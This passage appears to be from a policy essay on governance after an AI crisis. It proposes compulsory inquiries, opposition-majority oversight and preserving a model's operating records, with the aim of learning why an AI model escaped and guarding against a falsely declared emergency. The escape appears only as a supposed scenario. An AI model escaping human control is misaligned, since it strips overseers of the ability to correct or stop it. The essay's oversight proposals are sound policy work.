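A compulsory inquiry like Canada's would not slow an honest response, because it starts only after the emergency ends. It could find out why the AI model escaped and which companies were slow to act. Chatham House also recommends auditing what worked and what did not after an AI crisis, preferably through an international body such as a network of government AI safety institutes.

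An inquiry would work against the false emergency only as a deterrent, because it would report long after the election. It might well deter a president who expected to leave office and face the consequences of its findings, but not one who expected to control who ran it. The opposition should therefore have a majority on the inquiry, as in Ackerman's plan. The law should also require companies and government departments to preserve the model and its operating records from the moment the order is issued, and to send a sealed copy to a court. Otherwise the investigators may never find out whether the model had escaped.
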